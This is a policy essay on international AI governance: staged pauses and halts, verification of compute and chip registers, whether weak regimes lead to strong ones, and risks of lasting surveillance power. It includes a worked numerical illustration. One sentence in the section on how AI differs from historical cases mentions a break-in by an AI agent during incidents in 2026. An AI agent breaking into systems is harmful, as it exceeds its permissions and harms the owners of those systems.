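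How much a staged plan needs China's participation depends partly on what happens to Chinese developers when American ones slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy proven methods, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. By this reasoning, limits on American compute would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American pause. The two views are compatible because companies that slow down still make progress, unlike companies that pause. Together they suggest that the United States could begin on its own with disclosures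 and a moderate compute cap, but that a long halt would need China's participation.

Only two of these arrangements would be strictly interim. Plan A's halt would have a named successor, and so would a research cap if the government introducing it also committed to a more durable regime. MIRI's agreement has no end date, although its members would review it every three years, and most proposals for an agency call for a permanent one.

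### How a halt would end

Critics of a long halt ask how it would end safely. Members of the AI Futures Project raise this objection to "Plan S", their name for a complete and lasting pause, which is close to what MIRI wants. They argue that treaties eventually fail, as the START agreements did after about thirty years, and they think even a well-run pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade. They argue that a race that resumed after a sudden collapse might be more dangerous than one governments had planned for, and that a longer halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed.

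Scher and colleagues reply with conditions for lifting the restrictions. These might include a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They accept that world leaders may want to add others, such as a remedy for unemployment. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but nobody knows whether it would be long enough, so they prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end early. They admit that the agreement might fail, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

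The halt would end only when the United States and China both agreed that the world had met the conditions, and there is no timetable for meeting them. Either country could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree, or leave after twelve months' notice. A country that left would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips, but this would be very hard to enforce against the United States or China.

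A related criticism of Plan A is that it recommends resuming training because its writers could not say what the world would do with a longer pause. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide. A member of the group answered that doing this across the population would take at least thirty years, and that the world could prepare in other ways, such as better public understanding and monitoring that protects privacy. Another commenter objected that open research would spread the discoveries that make AI dangerous on modest hardware. The group replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that the group was open to stricter limits if governments would support them. It added that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

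The proposal for verified disclosures is the least complete about what happens afterward, because the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain is useful only if governments adopt something like Plan A or Plan S before it ends. Leading companies disagree with at least the stricter of these plans. Amodei rejects a pause, and Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, wants him to say whether he would still object if every relevant developer had to stop.

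## Whether a weak first regime helps or hinders a stronger one

The staged plans for AI monitoring assume that a modest first step makes the next one easier. Some critics think a weak regime makes the next step harder because it reduces the pressure for a stronger one. Others worry that monitoring will expand too far and give governments or a few companies lasting control over AI research. Each of these arguments depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

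### Starting weak

The case for starting with a weak regime has four premises: (1) governments cannot agree on a strong regime now; (2) they can agree on a weak one; (3) running it would give them data, skills and some trust in each other; and (4) these would make them more likely to agree on a strong regime later.

Many commentators in the autumn of 2026 thought a strong regime was out of reach. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees little appetite among the great powers for new arms control and expects them to resist any limits on a fast-changing technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, as saying that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Each side also suspects that the other would gain.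 According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a slowdown that included China would freeze the race while the United States was ahead, and Beijing understood Amodei's proposal that way. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog feared instead that China could sign Plan A, cheat, and benefit from slower American progress even if its secret project failed.

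MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) disputes the premise with examples of rivals who joined forces against a common threat. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI argues that the United States and China would accept an agreement that required large sacrifices if they saw superintelligence as a danger on that scale, though it concedes that the danger is less clear than an invading army and not external in the same way. The list includes only coalitions that formed, so it does not show how often threatened rivals fail to unite. These allies also did not have to let each other's inspectors into their most secret plants.

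Even so, the examples show that governments can change their minds about a rival within days, so it makes sense to have a strong agreement drafted while running a weak one. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to that scenario, gives similar advice. It cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

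The premise that governments can agree on something weak has better support, since the United States and China did so in September 2026. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* rates warnings about incidents as the most feasible kind of cooperation between the two countries. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but was unnecessary at that stage. She thought the two presidents only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

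An agreement may be easy to reach because it changes very little. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define an agreement's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States seldom spend years negotiating treaties they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may show only that the treaties required little. Downs and his coauthors compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before. The rehearsals may still have been useful, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

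By this measure the US-China channel is very shallow. Lonergan points out that it does not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of verification. She also reports that in the spring of 2026 a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries. Even a shallow agreement can be useful if it lets an official question the other side about such a report before anyone acts on it.

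### Learning from a weak regime

Harack and colleagues describe in detail how states could start with light verification and strengthen it as they learn. A state could hand over an encrypted list of its sensitive sites, which would commit it to the contents without revealing them, and disclose parts of the list later, with shorter delays as confidence grew. States could exempt a few data centres from scrutiny and reduce the number of exemptions over time. Neutral inspectors could do the work until rivals were ready to inspect each other. Verification could begin with finished models and later extend to training. Checking only finished models would catch a forbidden run too late to stop it, but some states might accept monitoring only on those terms.

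Imperfect checks can also be much stronger together. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. If the checks fail independently, the chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. Some checks are not independent. For example, a power meter and auditors at the same declared data centre would both miss an undeclared building.

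The skills officials gain from a first regime depend on the work they do under it. Officials who run an incident channel learn to talk to each other in an emergency, but get no practice in counting chips or checking a training run. A state's encrypted list may be false, and nobody would find out until the state had to open it, so Harack and colleagues want some disclosures to be chosen at random or by the other side. Trust can also disappear faster than it grew. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

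The last premise, that experience makes a stronger agreement more likely, resembles an argument that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). "Hard" law is binding and precise, and gives another body authority to interpret and apply it. "Soft" law is weaker in at least one of these ways. Soft law is easier to negotiate and requires states to give up less independence, so they can try out an arrangement when its effects are uncertain and harden it later. However, Abbott and Snidal also argue that states often choose soft law because it suits them and may be content to keep it, so it is not merely a stage on the way to hard law.

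According to Lonergan, the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 eventually led to a 1987 agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both countries, and the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises in 2013. Over those fifty years the arrangement gained staff and new subjects, but it remained a way to communicate, and limits on weapons came from separate negotiations.

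### Whether weak rules can harden without penalties

Some scholars think penalties matter little. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best known of them, argue that most breaches result from unclear rules, a lack of capacity or changing circumstances, so openness, technical help and negotiation should be enough to correct them. If so, a body that only collected information and discussed it with governments would already have most of what a strong regime needs.

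Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from keeping the deal. A 5% cut holds if each country threatens to suspend the deal for two periods after a breach. Even the threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States that faithfully exchange notices of training runs might therefore still break a limit on those runs, because they would gain much more from breaking the limit than from withholding notices.

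The history of oil pollution supports this argument. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain any ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fines, and compliance became almost perfect. In trade, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994, and some scholars credit this pressure with producing the WTO's stronger dispute procedure.

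In both cases the weak regime provided an organisation and years of experience, but the stronger regime also depended heavily on penalties. The tanker rules also suggest that a first AI regime should require operators to install equipment such as power meters, because an inspector can check whether a meter is installed much more easily than whether an operator has kept a promise about what its chips will compute.

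### Starting small

A regime could also begin with a few committed members and demanding rules. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that admitting states in a planned sequence can greatly reduce the usual conflict between wide membership and deep commitments. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

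Suppose nine states' preferred monitoring rules score 9, 8, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 for strictness on a scale from 0 to 10. If all nine write the rules together by majority vote, they will probably settle on the middle preference, 4. If the three states that want the strictest rules begin alone, they can set the level at 8 and then admit others that want the benefits of membership enough to accept it. They can admit three more without giving the newcomers enough votes to weaken the rules, or five if weakening the rules takes two-thirds of the votes.

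For AI, the states most willing to start, such as the six behind the Paris call, are not the ones that matter most. The Brussels Times reports that China is promoting its own approach through the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in July 2026. Merging two small groups with different rules might be harder than it would have been for the individual states to join one of them. Starting small may work better among companies within one country, where a legislature can later extend the rules to every developer.

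### How a weak start could get in the way

The opposing argument is that political attention is scarce and a weak regime uses some of it up. The regime also reassures the public, and those who benefit from weak rules defend them. Meanwhile, AI changes faster than governments can correct the rules.

If Friedman was right about crises, a government that responds to one with a voluntary accord, as the White House did in September 2026, may have to wait years for another chance. But adopting one measure does not use up political attention. The Brussels Times cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Much of that anger is about electricity bills and has little to do with training runs, but it shows that AI can stay on the political agenda without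 a single dramatic event. A monitoring office that publishes regular reports could help keep it there.

The evidence that a weak regime falsely reassures people, and so reduces demand for a stronger one, is suggestive at best. Downs and colleagues describe an agreement to protect the Mediterranean whose members reached consensus by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and who had no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. Many observers admired it as an example of what scientific experts could achieve across borders, while pollution increased. Politicians could likewise point to reports from AI developers as proof that training was safe. But the Mediterranean case does not show that the public would have demanded a stronger agreement if the weak one had not existed. Reports can also alarm people when they reveal something bad.

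A weak regime may reassure officials more than the public. Lonergan warns that negotiating this kind of measure can become an end in itself and distract from the practical security benefits intended. The US-China dialogue seems open to this danger because a government can call another meeting a success even if it produces no decisions.

Companies will try to shape the rules. Harack and colleagues expect some of them to lobby against verification, move their supply chains, or adjust technical standards so that less of their work falls under the requirements. After the United States limited chip sales to China, Nvidia designed several new chips for the Chinese market. Politicians can also prefer weak rules. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders set penalties for breaking trade rules high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when an important industry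 demands it. A government might want the same freedom in case its military asked for a forbidden training run.

Not everyone who benefits from a weak regime will defend it, however. A company that already pays for audits may want the law to make its competitors pay for them too, and Amodei has asked for legislation that would do so. Among the historical cases, only American policy on the nuclear test ban comes close to being an example of a government refusing a stronger regime because it thought the weak one was enough.

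The premise about speed is the hardest to dismiss. Leicht and Singer (2026) say in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. Nuclear safeguards took decades to strengthen. *Introducing Plan A* describes a point after which no strong agreement would be possible. That point would come when a university's computers were powerful enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could then hide a few of them and rivals could no longer check each other.

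But time also passes while governments hold out for a strong regime. The need for speed is a reason not to start with a weak regime only if doing so delays a stronger one, either by taking up negotiators' time or by giving them an excuse to stop. It causes no delay if they would otherwise have agreed on nothing.

### Monitoring that nobody can remove

Both of these arguments rest on the assumption that a strong regime is worth reaching. According to the argument about lasting power, it may not be, because monitoring outlives the emergency that justified it, AI monitoring would reveal far more than compliance, governments could easily drop the limits on its use, and those in charge would end up deciding what research others may do.

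Monitoring bodies tend to outlast the circumstances in which they began, especially if they continue by default. Agreements between rivals often collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did, but the monitoring that each government had built at home to comply with them could continue. Power meters, chip registers and reporting laws could stay after the other country's inspectors left, though no foreign government would then be checking how they were used.

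*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, concentrates on what the monitors could see. The plan would put nearly all AI computing in places where governments could read the data passing through. Under the plan's forecast, nearly all business, engineering and politics would depend on AI, so governments could watch almost everything people do. Some users would be promised that companies would not store their requests. According to the critique, the plan allows this protection in full on computing equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide, about one-millionth of the total, and in part on 100 million, about a thousandth. Another 100 billion would have neither full nor partial protection.

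This objection applies much less to a weak regime. Neither a register of chips nor a notice that a training run has begun reveals users' data, such as what they ask a chatbot. The risk to privacy grows as verification becomes stricter, because a suspicious inspector will want to know what the chips are doing. Devices that report only whether a developer has complied would help, if they worked and if governments did not replace them with something more revealing.

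The critique questions whether governments would keep their promises about privacy. Plan A has an elaborate mechanism to stop the United States or China from leaving the deal, but little to stop either one from ending the protection for users. A reader who commented on the critique argued more generally that for any plan governments and companies might adopt, there is a similar one that gives them more power, and that they would have every reason to choose it. The worry has some basis, since American intelligence used the Iraq inspections.

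In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that every alternative except a complete pause would lead to worse surveillance. Plan A would give more companies and countries access to the most advanced AI, and let the public see how developers trained it. The member added that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had full privacy. That weakens the objection to the plan's design, but it does not explain what would make a government keep the privacy protections. The member also asked the critics for a better way to stop governments from becoming authoritarian, which no AI treaty is likely to provide.

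Giving a regime power over research raises the problem of who decides what to ban. In the scenario, countries ban training methods that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. When the United States and China disagree about a method that would let AI learn on the job, their leaders threaten each other by telephone until they reach a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to replace such bargaining with settled procedures, as the WTO's rules on disputes are meant to do. The project answered that it had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better system, but that bargaining with shared information would still improve on the present. If an interim body began without a procedure for disputes, its strongest members might end up settling them on their own terms.

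A cap on research adopted while a few companies are ahead could also protect them from newcomers, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. The Brussels Times reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed Amodei's call to pace AI development, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. It calls the division as much commercial as philosophical, but accepts that the safety concerns are real.

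Expiry dates and narrow mandates are the usual ways to keep a regime from holding power indefinitely. They also make the regime harder to preserve, as happened when the panel on North Korea closed after a veto blocked its renewal. A domestic law with an expiry date is less likely to lapse this way, since a legislature can renew it by majority vote.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a strong regime is worth 1, a weak one 0.1 and no regime 0. A government that refuses anything weak has a 20% chance of getting the strong regime directly, so holding out is worth 0.2. If q is the chance that a weak regime leads to the strong one, starting weak is worth

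q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1

This is more than 0.2 if

q > (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11%

Starting weak can therefore be the better choice even when it is less likely to produce a strong regime, because the weak one is worth something by itself. Now suppose that false reassurance makes a weak regime slightly worse than none, with a value of −0.05. The condition becomes

q > (0.2 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 24%

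The weak regime now has to be more likely than holding out to lead to a strong one. Five of the seven strictly interim regimes compared earlier grew stronger, a share well above either figure, but that sample favours successes.

The most important thing the model leaves out is time. Suppose that each year without a strong regime carries a 10% chance of the disaster that regime is meant to prevent. If holding out succeeds, it takes two years, and the strong regime is then worth 0.9² = 0.81. Starting with a weak regime takes ten years to lead to a strong one, which is then worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the weak regime's own value is unchanged, the required chances rise sharply.

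| Value of a weak regime that never grows | Required chance, ignoring time | Required chance, if the weak route takes ten years and the direct route two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 25% |
| −0.05 | 24% | 53% |

The model also assumes that governments must choose between starting with a weak regime and trying for a strong one, but they may not have to. They could try for a strong regime first and accept a weak one if the talks failed. This would always be better than starting weak if the attempt required no time or resources and left the weak option open. But the attempt would take time, and failure might leave the two sides less willing to agree on anything. Governments could also run a weak regime while negotiating a strong one, as the parties to the interim Iran deal did.

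People who fear lasting power would change a different number. Suppose they think a strong regime would do harm and value it at −0.5, but still value the weak one at 0.1. Compared with having no regime at all, they should accept the weak one only if

0.1 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q > 0

which means that q must be below about 17%. A supporter of strong rules and an opponent could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to start, because one hopes that the regime will grow and the other hopes that it will not.

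### How AI differs from the historical cases

Speed is the clearest difference, but it is not an equally strong objection to every weak measure. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000, or three times the cluster in the earlier example. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would be missing, more than three times as many, but they were considering outside researchers, who lack governments' access to sales records.

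According to the essay, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A larger hidden stock would presumably shorten that time, and every year of unrecorded sales makes the stock harder to trace. When technology moves fast, it is therefore more urgent to start a chip register, even one that nobody can enforce yet, but not more urgent to start a dialogue that produces no records.

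AI may also lack a clear warning like the one that strengthened nuclear safeguards after 1991. Inspectors could see Iraq's enrichment equipment and agree on what it was for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence, which relies partly on radar to detect missile launches. By contrast, the evidence that an AI system had become dangerous might be the opinions of experts who disagree. A break-in by an AI agent is easier to recognise, and the incidents of 2026 led to new promises within weeks. But a regime that improves only after visible failures may miss gradual ones.

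Private companies have had to deal with international monitors before, including coal companies, drug manufacturers and owners of nuclear plants. Governments now depend more on the companies for expertise, as they do with AI developers. As The Indian Express explains, restraint also has to hold among both companies and countries, since either may lose to rivals if it slows down.

However, private ownership makes one part of the problem easier. Downs and colleagues worry about agreements between states because nobody can reliably punish a state. Governments and the European Commission can punish companies, so rules inside one jurisdiction could become much deeper before any treaty does. This favours starting with domestic law, at least for governments willing to enforce it against their own leading companies.

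Lonergan argues that AI is hard to control partly because it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem, but they could track the nuclear material. An inspector can walk past rows of chips in an AI data centre without learning much, whereas seeing an advanced weapon in a factory may reveal its secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to build AI data centres away from military bases and other sensitive sites. States could do this without any agreement, and it would make later inspections easier to accept.

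AI might also do some of the verifying. It could compare thousands of declarations with satellite images, sales records and power readings, so a small monitoring body could take on more work without waiting for its members to pay for more inspectors. That would help a weak regime grow. But AI could also help cheaters produce convincing false records, and a state would have reason to distrust an AI inspector trained by its rival.

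Harack and colleagues are particularly doubtful about using AI to watch researchers continuously. They think it is easier to account for all the most advanced chips than for everyone who might know a secret. Even complete records of the people being watched would not prove that nobody else was doing forbidden work. A system with access to everything those researchers said and did would also be an extremely valuable target for spies. Automated analysis also makes it more realistic to fear that a government would hold on to its monitoring power, because it would no longer need large numbers of staff to read what its monitors collected.
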